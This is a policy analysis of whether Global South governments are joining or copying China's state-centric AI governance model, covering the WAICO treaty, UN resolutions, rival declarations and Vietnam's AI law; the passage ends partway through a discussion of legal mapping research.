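# Will China's state-centric AI governance model win adherents in the Global South?

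## What China proposes and what adopting it would mean

Under China's state-centric model of AI governance, each state decides alone how to control artificial intelligence at home, and governments write the international rules, rather than companies or civil groups. Outside analysts call the model "state-centric", while Chinese officials talk about sovereignty, development and fairness between nations. Since October 2023, Chinese officials have pitched it mainly to the Global South, a political label with no fixed membership for the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

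Those countries can take up China's model in three separate ways. A government can join the institutions that China founds. It can copy the rules that China applies to its own companies. Or its ministries, firms and citizens can use Chinese technology without holding any view on governance. In practice, countries may do one of these without the others. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the usual pattern as a patchwork: a data protection law on the European model, cloud services from American firms, digital infrastructure built with Chinese support, and ethical principles from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. A government's signature on an agreement in Shanghai is therefore evidence that it is joining a Chinese-founded institution, but of little else. A statute is evidence of copying only if something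 in it is distinctively Chinese, and download figures for Chinese technology are a poor guide to what laws a parliament will pass.

### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents sovereignty mainly as a duty on suppliers. Companies that sell AI abroad should obey the host country's laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in another state's "social systems and social order". It states that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. China wants AI technology available on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive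 groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, implicitly criticising American chip export controls. On safety, the initiative calls for testing by level of risk, human control at all times, and systems that people can review and trace. It also supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

Premier Li Qiang presented the follow-up, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its thirteen points concern development more than control: power supply and data centres, shared datasets, AI in farming and health care, low-power chips, and early use of AI in public services. The plan calls for the UN to be the "main channel", working through a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue. One point covers capacity building, meaning training,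 computing power, technology and advice for countries that lack them. Another covers safety, with proposals ranging from risk assessment to shared information about threats and a joint emergency response.

Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan binds anyone, including China. The Initiative's list begins "we would like to suggest the following", and China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General only for reference, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Action Plan's verbs are "encourage", "support" and "explore". Neither document has signatories, deadlines or sums of money. The binding part of the package is the treaty behind the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based body founded in July 2026. The treaty binds only the states that join it. China's legislature ratified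 it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Suggestions can still become technical standards. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that in November 2023 an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed that the Initiative serve as a guiding framework for such standards. China can also promote its approach through money and training. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the planning commission and other departments issued a further plan in July 2026, covering eight areas such as data, computing power, open source and talent. On the same day, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, or 1,000 a year,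 which is few for the whole developing world.

Neither of the two main texts contains the phrase "human rights", but both condemn bias and defend privacy, and the Initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. The Action Plan's thirteenth point endorses "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, researchers and civil groups take part alongside governments. These positions are easy to agree with, so agreement is weak evidence of support for China's state-centric model. Tiered risk management, for example, is also the core of European AI law, so a country that introduces it is acting in line with the Initiative's advice but may not have been influenced by it.

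### How China regulates AI at home

The rules inside China are different. Cai and Guan summarize them as registration in advance, penalties afterwards, and obligations about content. China introduced them gradually, with the CAC leading the work. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023.

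Filing is the base of the system. A company whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the CAC, along with a self-assessment. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI extend this requirement to chatbots and image generators, and Article 17 adds a security assessment. In practice, a large public chatbot must pass this assessment before release. Article 4 requires output to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. The measures exempt research and in-house use as long as the company offers no service to the public in mainland China, so the filing regime does not automatically apply to a Chinese model used overseas.

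The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces how regulators have kept adding requirements, up to April 2026. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed two labels, an explicit one that the user can see or hear and an implicit one inside the file. Guidelines that ten government departments issued in April 2026 require firms to set up internal ethics committees and tie the ethics review to the algorithm filing. Systems that can influence public opinion or people's emotions, or that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake, must also pass a review by experts whom the government convenes. Local regulators have acted against services that never filed.

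An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into China's national legislation for the first time. In early November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national AI law but that the government would speed up work on comprehensive legislation.

### Whether another country could copy it

Beijing has not publicly asked other countries to copy its AI rules, and its diplomatic texts contain no request to adopt algorithm filing, pre-release assessment or Chinese content rules. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels regulation think tank, concludes that China wants a global system under the UN but does not expressly call for harmonised policies worldwide. Some Chinese advisers argue against exporting the rules. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, another Fudan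 report, recommends that China "not make specific regulatory systems a prerequisite for technical assistance". This recommendation does not show what the government does, but it is consistent with the published record.

The system may not work elsewhere. According to CERRE, it relies on an unusual relationship between state and business, in which private firms operate in markets, sometimes with considerable freedom, but as instruments of state plans. When a regulator in Beijing wants changes to a chatbot, it can press a Chinese developer that has a great deal to lose by refusing. Most governments in the Global South have no such domestic company. Cai and Guan, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, note that the United States and China produced the most significant AI models in 2025, while other countries in the selected figures produced fewer than ten in total. Africa has about 260 data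 centres, compared with roughly 369 in China and more than 4,400 in the United States. A ministry that copied the Chinese filing system would mostly be registering foreign products. Its main threat would be a ban, and it might have no staff able to check the filings.

China's lack of a single AI statute also makes its approach harder to adopt. A legislature that wanted to follow it would have to assemble it from departmental measures that depend on older Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, whereas the European approach is set out in one document.

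But countries that cannot adopt China's whole model can still adopt parts of it. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, offers the internet as a precedent. At first, few countries copied the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Today Iran and Russia, as well as democracies such as India and Indonesia, use shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance to control what people see online. Basu adds that domestic politics explains most of this, and that it is not necessarily imitation of China.

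The same difficulty will arise in any search for Chinese influence in AI law, because governments have their own reasons for wanting to control chatbots. A labelling rule is weak evidence of Chinese influence, since European law has one too. A requirement to register chatbots with the state before release, or to keep their output in line with official ideology, would be much stronger evidence.

### The European and American alternatives

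The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a binding law that regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. It bans some practices, puts heavy compliance duties on high-risk systems and sets separate requirements for general-purpose models. It is based on protecting individual rights, whereas China's rules start from social stability and development. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Cai and Guan think the Act appeals to poorer countries because it offers a clear template with high legitimacy. The danger is that these countries would face the compliance costs before they have a domestic industry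 to bear them.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to offer other countries, so its government promotes American technology instead. Its Action Plan of July 2025 aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure at home and get other countries to adopt the American AI "stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and standards. Basu reads the plan's diplomacy as limited to countering Chinese influence in governance bodies, with no agenda of its own. American influence therefore reaches developing countries mostly through cloud contracts, access to models and chip supply. CERRE argues that by asserting influence over the entire stack, Washington has moved closer to the Chinese model it says it is competing with.

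### Competing predictions

Chinese leaders expect their offer to succeed because it is fair. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. Yao argues that computing power, data and talent are concentrating in a few countries and firms. Without help, Yao says, developing countries will keep providing data, buying products and following other people's rules, while export controls and closed technology alliances narrow their options further. Yao adds that China can supply the whole chain from data centres to applications, and that its insistence on sovereignty matches these countries' wish for "autonomous development". *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise presents WAICO as giving the Global South more representation and a greater voice.

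The case is strongest in showing need, which hardly anyone disputes. It is weaker in arguing that need will lead to allegiance, since a country short of computing power can accept Chinese servers without adopting China's principles. These scholars are also not neutral. The Fudan centre behind both reports has strong support from Shanghai's municipal government, and in the first issue of its journal the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) stated the aim of advancing a "Chinese approach" to AI governance. Their concessions are therefore more interesting than their praise. Cai and Guan acknowledge worries about technological dependence on China and about cross-border data rules. They expect countries in the Global South to coordinate loosely on practical matters such as affordable computing power and data in local languages, rather than form a bloc behind anyone.

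Basu sees the same activity as an effort to make state control respectable. He calls Chinese diplomacy at the UN and Chinese technology projects abroad "two sides of the same coin" because the projects extend China's material power, while the diplomacy legitimises AI governance that favours the state over individual liberties. He thinks wholesale alignment is unlikely, since many developing countries will consider a vision built around public order but also see value in human rights safeguards. In May 2026 he observed that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but this was out of date within two months, when governments signed the WAICO agreement.

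Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, explains how normalisation might happen without any country copying a law. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, he argues that institutions matter because they convene governments, train officials and set technical standards. He expects this work to shape what counts as best practice over time, and member states to carry those practices into more influential forums. Caster thinks China's bid is for now "more aspirational than impactful". The mechanism is plausible but slow and hard to observe, so a lack of Chinese-style statutes in 2026 would not refute it. Testing it would probably take several years of watching how WAICO members vote and whom they send for training.

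Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, argues that on present evidence WAICO is mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it is a mistake to start by treating it as a norm-setting body. She finds it as vague as other recent Chinese initiatives. She attributes its appeal to the capabilities members hope to gain, helped by erratic American policy on access to advanced models. If norms spread at all, she expects them to come with infrastructure and models rather than through documents. On this view, tracking which projects get built is more useful than counting signatures, which shows almost nothing about whether norms are spreading.

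In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) expect countries to combine governance models rather than settle on a single winner, because regional bodies are already doing so. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives so that none dominates, and the African Union is building its own institutions. Their key term is "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can do the same job. For example, the EU tackles biased algorithms through legal compliance, while Southeast Asian governments use voluntary standards and notices to users. The two approaches can coexist without either side adopting the other's rules.

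This is probably the safest of the predictions, but partly because it is so loose that nearly any outcome short of total alignment would fit it. It also rests on official documents that end in 2024, before the Action Plan or WAICO existed. The Cambridge paper also plays down the difficulty of combining rules from different sources. Cai and Guan, who predict much the same behaviour, point out that such rules may be incompatible, and that the domestic regulator, often the weakest institution involved, has to reconcile them.

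## What governments have signed

### At the United Nations

China's AI proposals have had their widest support in the UN General Assembly, where support commits governments to the least. The Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one in July. Morning Star counted 123 co-sponsors for the American text, including China, and Fortune (2024) reported more than 140 for the Chinese text. The Assembly has 193 members, so more than 70 must have co-sponsored both. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity building.

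Both texts passed by consensus, a low bar that requires only that no delegation ask for a vote. Neither is binding, and a government with no interest in China's views on sovereignty could still welcome help with training and equipment. Even the United States, which does not share those views, allowed the Chinese resolution to pass.

Sponsoring a text takes a little more effort than staying silent. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 26 early sponsors of the Chinese draft. By early August 2026, 14 of them, including China, had signed the WAICO treaty, compared with about one in five UN members overall. Early sponsorship therefore did identify some of China's closer partners, but the other 12 sponsors, among them Egypt, Nigeria and Qatar, had not signed.

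China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal UN caucus. Basu counts eighty countries and UN entities in the group. It runs seminars and events, and attending them creates no obligations.

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved, in a recorded vote, the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research and makes no rules. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions, so 72 member states cast no vote. The United States strongly objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). It was nearly alone in voting against the panel, but the 117 votes in favour were not endorsements of China. The panel's co-chairs are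 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, produced better evidence for China. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that its organisers gathered beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. Chinese diplomats have counted on this preference since 2023. However, the ranking groups all governments together and doesn't show whom they want help from. At India's AI summit in February, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay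 for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. If donors ever financed it, those countries would have a source of help that was neither Chinese nor American.

### The Shanghai organisation

Joining WAICO is a bigger step than sponsoring a resolution, because WAICO has a treaty. China proposed the body in July 2025 but did not secure formal approval at that year's conference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres present.

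SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarises the agreement. Any state may join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The organisation's first priority is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on digital cooperation and development. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer its staff prepared with AI assistance, also lists technical standards and interoperability as part of the mandate.

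The agreement reflects China's state-centric model mainly in the principle that the organisation respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". SESEC mentions no duty on members to change their own laws. Neither SESEC nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) explains how the Council votes, who funds the budget, what members must do, or how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. Those details matter more than the principles, because a WAICO in which every member had an equal vote and paid a share of the budget would be very different from one that China financed and staffed.

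Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, which brought SESEC's list to 37.

| Region (SESEC's grouping) | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
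| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the number of founding members had reached 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of them to ratify the treaty, so nearly four months after the ceremony the others had only signed it.

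This is still far more support than Basu found in May. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC quotes, the 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, though about 1.4 billion of those people are in China.

Large countries are also missing from SESEC's list, including India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt, Mexico, Bangladesh and Nigeria, Africa's most populous country. The list also omits the 38th member, so one of the absent countries may since have signed. Only 13 of Africa's 54 countries appear. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, many more than the number of signatories, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

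The signatures of Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar were predictable, because their governments already favour tight state control of information and did not need China to persuade them. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces an AI declaration by that Eurasian security and economic bloc, and all nine states whose leaders the declaration names are now WAICO signatories. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Senegal are more informative cases, since they hold competitive elections and have other partners to choose from.

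Ethiopia gave technology as its reason for joining WAICO. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes a ministry statement that the decision reflects a commitment to "artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation". The ministry also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, which no government would dispute. This is one country's statement, reported by Chinese state media, but it fits the view that members are joining for the capabilities they hope to gain.

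It is unclear what the signatories will gain. Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years, which would give each African country about 18 a year if Africa received all of them. He also promised cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that now has eleven members. India's World describes the training places as intended for developing countries in general, not WAICO members specifically. The groups that will have centres also include many countries outside WAICO. Egypt, for example, could use an African Union or BRICS centre without joining WAICO. A government therefore gives up little by staying out, at least until WAICO has its own money to distribute.

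### Rival lists

Governments in the Global South have signed several AI texts since 2023, including WAICO. The figures below for the two American initiatives come from Tanner and colleagues, and the New Delhi figure is from the South Centre.

| Text | Date | Backers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of advanced AI |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
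| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Pax Silica declaration | December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 92 by March 2026 | Wider access to AI |
| AI Opportunity Partnership statement | June 2026 | 35, including the US | Growth-oriented AI policy |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 38 by November 2026 | Capacity building and cooperation |

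Only the WAICO agreement is a treaty. The first three texts and the New Delhi Declaration come from a series of summits that Britain began in 2023, and their signatories do not divide into US and Chinese camps. China signed at Bletchley alongside the United States, did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, and signed in Paris when the United States and Britain refused. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed at Bletchley.

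India's New Delhi Declaration is the most awkward comparison for China because its themes are so similar. According to the South Centre, it supports open-source AI, fairer access for developing countries and international cooperation that respects national sovereignty. It also calls for companies and civil groups to take part, which China's own Action Plan endorses too. More than twice as many countries signed in New Delhi as in Shanghai, so governments can clearly support sovereignty and development in AI without going through Beijing. This does not mean India is the more popular leader, because a summit declaration is easier to sign than a treaty.

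The American lists are closer to WAICO in size. Pax Silica gained ten partners at its June 2026 summit in Washington. Six are in the Global South (Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the other four are the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed the AI Opportunity Partnership statement. Latin America looks divided, since Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed in Shanghai, but none of the five Latin American countries that joined Pax Silica at the summit is on SESEC's list for WAICO.

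### Countries that signed both or chose between them

Kazakhstan has joined both the American initiative Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that joining WAICO does not mean taking China's side. It joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, sending a deputy prime minister who is also the minister for AI. It was also an early sponsor of China's 2024 resolution and is one of the nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's declaration. These commitments are compatible because Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and deals with supply chains, while WAICO offers training and technology. Kazakhstan can benefit from both until one side demands that it choose.

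Georgia has signed two agreements that are further apart in principle. It was an early signatory of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which commits countries to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* lists it beside the United States, Britain and the EU. On 31 July 2026 its ambassador in Beijing signed the WAICO agreement, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Few would count Georgia as part of the Global South, but its case shows that signing one of these agreements does not prevent a country from signing the other.

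Only one of Pax Silica's ten June partners, Kazakhstan, is also on SESEC's WAICO list, so dual membership is possible but still uncommon. Most hedging, in which a country keeps ties with rival powers to avoid depending on any of them, is less direct.

India has most clearly refused to join WAICO. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, around the time it hosted its own summit, and in July it sent fairly senior civil servants to Shanghai but did not sign. That left India as the only founding member of BRICS outside WAICO. India's World attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence in critical technology and to poor relations between the two countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, warns that staying out could isolate India and weaken its influence over AI rules. That seems overstated for a country that had just persuaded 92 governments to sign its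 declaration. The warning is more plausible within BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, because India belongs to both and India's World reports that Beijing plans to expand WAICO through them. Indian officials may end up discussing WAICO's projects without a vote on them. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* describes a similar trade-off, in which India gave up a seat at the discussions to avoid the strategic risks of a Beijing-led body.

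In June 2026, France brought Brazil, Kenya, India, Egypt and South Korea into the discussions at the summit of the G7, the group of rich democracies. A month later Brazil signed in Shanghai, and both it and Kenya became founding members of WAICO. Brazil had already shown that it could back much of China's language without joining a Chinese institution. In July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where leaders issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of governance and defended each country's right to regulate for itself.

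India, Egypt and the UAE supported the BRICS statement but then stayed off the WAICO list, while seven of the group's eleven members signed. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), another Fudan University report, gives good reasons for the members to act together, including their weak influence over international rules and the risk of having to follow European ones. But it also lists ways they diverge, including legislation, dependence on Western technology and "different perceptions of digital and AI sovereignty". If BRICS governments do not agree on what sovereignty means, their shared support for it is little evidence that they accept China's version.

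In the Gulf, access to American chips probably matters more than any declaration. Oman was a founding member of WAICO, and Iran signed two weeks later. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica early in 2026 and are not on the WAICO list, even though the UAE belongs to BRICS and Qatar sponsored China's 2024 resolution. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Washington had relaxed its restrictions on AI chips for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict. A government that wants large data centres needs advanced chips more than it needs a share of 5,000 training places.

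### How Washington helps and hurts its own offer

"We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, at the New Delhi summit. The State Department has put some money behind this goal. On 1 July it invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The pilot is useful to Panama, but it would do little for a country that mainly lacks computing power or trained staff.

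The United States has withdrawn from much of the diplomacy where capacity building takes place. Basu notes that at the start of 2026 it left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. It also cut staff and budgets for cyber diplomacy at the State Department. A White House senior adviser spoke for the United States at the Global Dialogue in July, ten days before Xi spoke in person in Shanghai.

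The most damaging episode came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models on 12 June and that they returned on 1 July. The Pax Silica summit took place between those dates, so American diplomats were collecting signatures for an AI partnership while their government was keeping the best American models from foreign users. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote on 1 July that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

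Thirty-four countries signed the American statement despite the damage. There is also no good evidence that the embargo led any country to sign up to WAICO, since China had proposed the organisation almost a year earlier. But the embargo gave ministers in developing countries a simple reason to want a second supplier, and China was offering to be one.

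## What governments have put into law and policy

Vietnam's new AI law takes its structure from Europe, even though Vietnam would be a likely candidate to copy China's rules. The country is a one-party communist state on China's border, its government already polices online speech, and it signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July 2026. The National Assembly passed the AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the regional law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted from" the EU's AI Act. Legislators dropped some of the EU's limits and gave the state wide discretion, but little of what they added is distinctively Chinese.

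### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's AI law has three risk tiers, according to Article 9 in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's English translation. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, legal rights or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. Published accounts disagree on the number of tiers, probably because the draft that the science minister presented in November 2025 had a fourth, "unacceptable" tier, as VietNamNet reported at the time. The final law has a list of prohibited acts instead.

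| | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, with separate duties for general-purpose models | High, medium and low risk | Mainly by a service's power to sway public opinion |
| Before release | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Notice to a ministry for medium and high risk; conformity assessment for high risk | Security assessment and filing for large public chatbots |
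| Prohibitions | Specific practices, such as social scoring | Broadly worded acts, including harmful falsified content | Content that incites subversion or harms national unity |
| Lead authority | European AI Office, with member states | Ministry of Science and Technology | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Vietnam differs most clearly from China in what it requires before a chatbot is released. A provider classifies its own system and, if the risk is medium or high, notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains that the portal then automatically generates an identification code and a confirmation, so the provider can launch without waiting for official approval. An ordinary chatbot would probably count as medium-risk. In China, a large chatbot would have to pass a security assessment first.

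High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, modelled on the EU's, against rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers can do many of these assessments themselves, and only some categories need an outside certifier. The prime minister decides which systems count as high-risk. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), the first list took effect on 15 August and has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. The other sectors are education, health care, banking, court proceedings, and ethnic and religious affairs. The list omits media, search and social networks, the services that matter most under a Chinese-style system built around public opinion.

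Vietnam's prohibitions are more protective of the state than the EU's. Legislators kept bans worded like the EU's on deceptive manipulation and on exploiting children, elderly people and people with disabilities. They left out the EU's bans on social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, which can restrain governments as well as companies. They also prohibited falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or "social safety", and any use of AI for acts that other laws forbid.

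Those other laws are strict. Le (2026), in *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, notes that the Cybersecurity Law already outlaws anti-state content. In December 2025 Vietnam sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a Berlin-based journalist, to 17 years in prison in absentia, and the indictment cited deepfakes of Communist Party leaders. The AI law was not yet in force, so the government hardly needed it to punish critics. The AI law does let officials hold an AI company liable if such a deepfake lacks the required label, but it has no equivalent of China's rule that chatbot output must uphold "core socialist values". The nearest provision is a general principle that AI should respect Vietnam's ethical standards and cultural values.

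Vietnam's AI law leaves details to later government regulations in 17 of its 35 articles, according to MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*. The paper also notes that the Ministry of Public Security oversees the creation of essential datasets across ministries and local governments. Under Article 16, important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure, partly to ensure "control capabilities". The state coordinates this infrastructure, which can include privately built facilities. Article 16 is the provision closest to China's emphasis on sovereignty, although it governs where AI runs, not what a chatbot may say.

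Vietnam's legislators moved away from the EU's approach to penalties. The EU can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of global annual revenue. Vietnam's November draft would have allowed fines of up to 2% of revenue, but the Assembly removed them, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. The enacted text provides for administrative and criminal sanctions but does not state amounts. The Ministry of Public Security has also used cybersecurity law against AI-made falsehoods. Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported in May that the ministry had proposed stricter penalties for such falsehoods. A decree on cybersecurity and personal data penalties took effect in August.

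There is little sign that Vietnam's drafters used Chinese law as their reference point. At a press conference in December, an official from the science ministry's digital technology institute compared the law with South Korea's and Japan's. MediaLaws suggests that a formal AI law also helps Vietnam look like a reliable partner under its trade agreement with the EU. Vietnam signed on to WAICO almost eight months after the vote, so membership cannot explain the law, though it could still influence the regulations that fill in the gaps.

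### Other WAICO members

Kazakhstan also has a risk-based AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law and unlike Vietnam's, it bans social scoring. Kazakhstan is unusual in belonging to both WAICO and Pax Silica while having an AI law that looks closer to the EU's approach than to either group's.

Brazil has been working on a European-style AI law since 2023 but has not passed one. Its bill, PL 2338/2023, would sort AI into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, but the lower house has not. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). On 16 July, the day Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the elections (*Congresso adia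 fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill, which includes a clause that would make AI developers pay copyright holders, was still not law on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

Brazil has some binding AI rules, which came from judicial bodies rather than Congress. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 resolution on AI used by the courts and a 2026 resolution on synthetic campaign material. Neither resolution puts duties on the developer of the underlying model.

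Kenya and South Africa have less AI law in force. A 2026 Kenyan bill would require AI providers to assess risks and a regulator to accredit AI auditors, but parliament has not passed it. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Neither country had a general AI law when its government joined WAICO in July, which may give Chinese training more influence there than in a country with settled rules.

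### Has anyone copied China's filing system?

There is no evidence so far that any country in the Global South has adopted Chinese-style filing of AI models or security assessments before release. The closest rule in force is Vietnam's notification duty, which a company can satisfy by declaring its own risk level. A 2023 Kenyan bill would have required licences for AI and robotics, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a bill that would have set up a professional society, with principles such as privacy and inclusion. Critics said it lacked effective enforcement.

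The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives the null result some support. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the original legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They looked for prohibitions and for duties to assess risk, evaluate models and report serious incidents. When a search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

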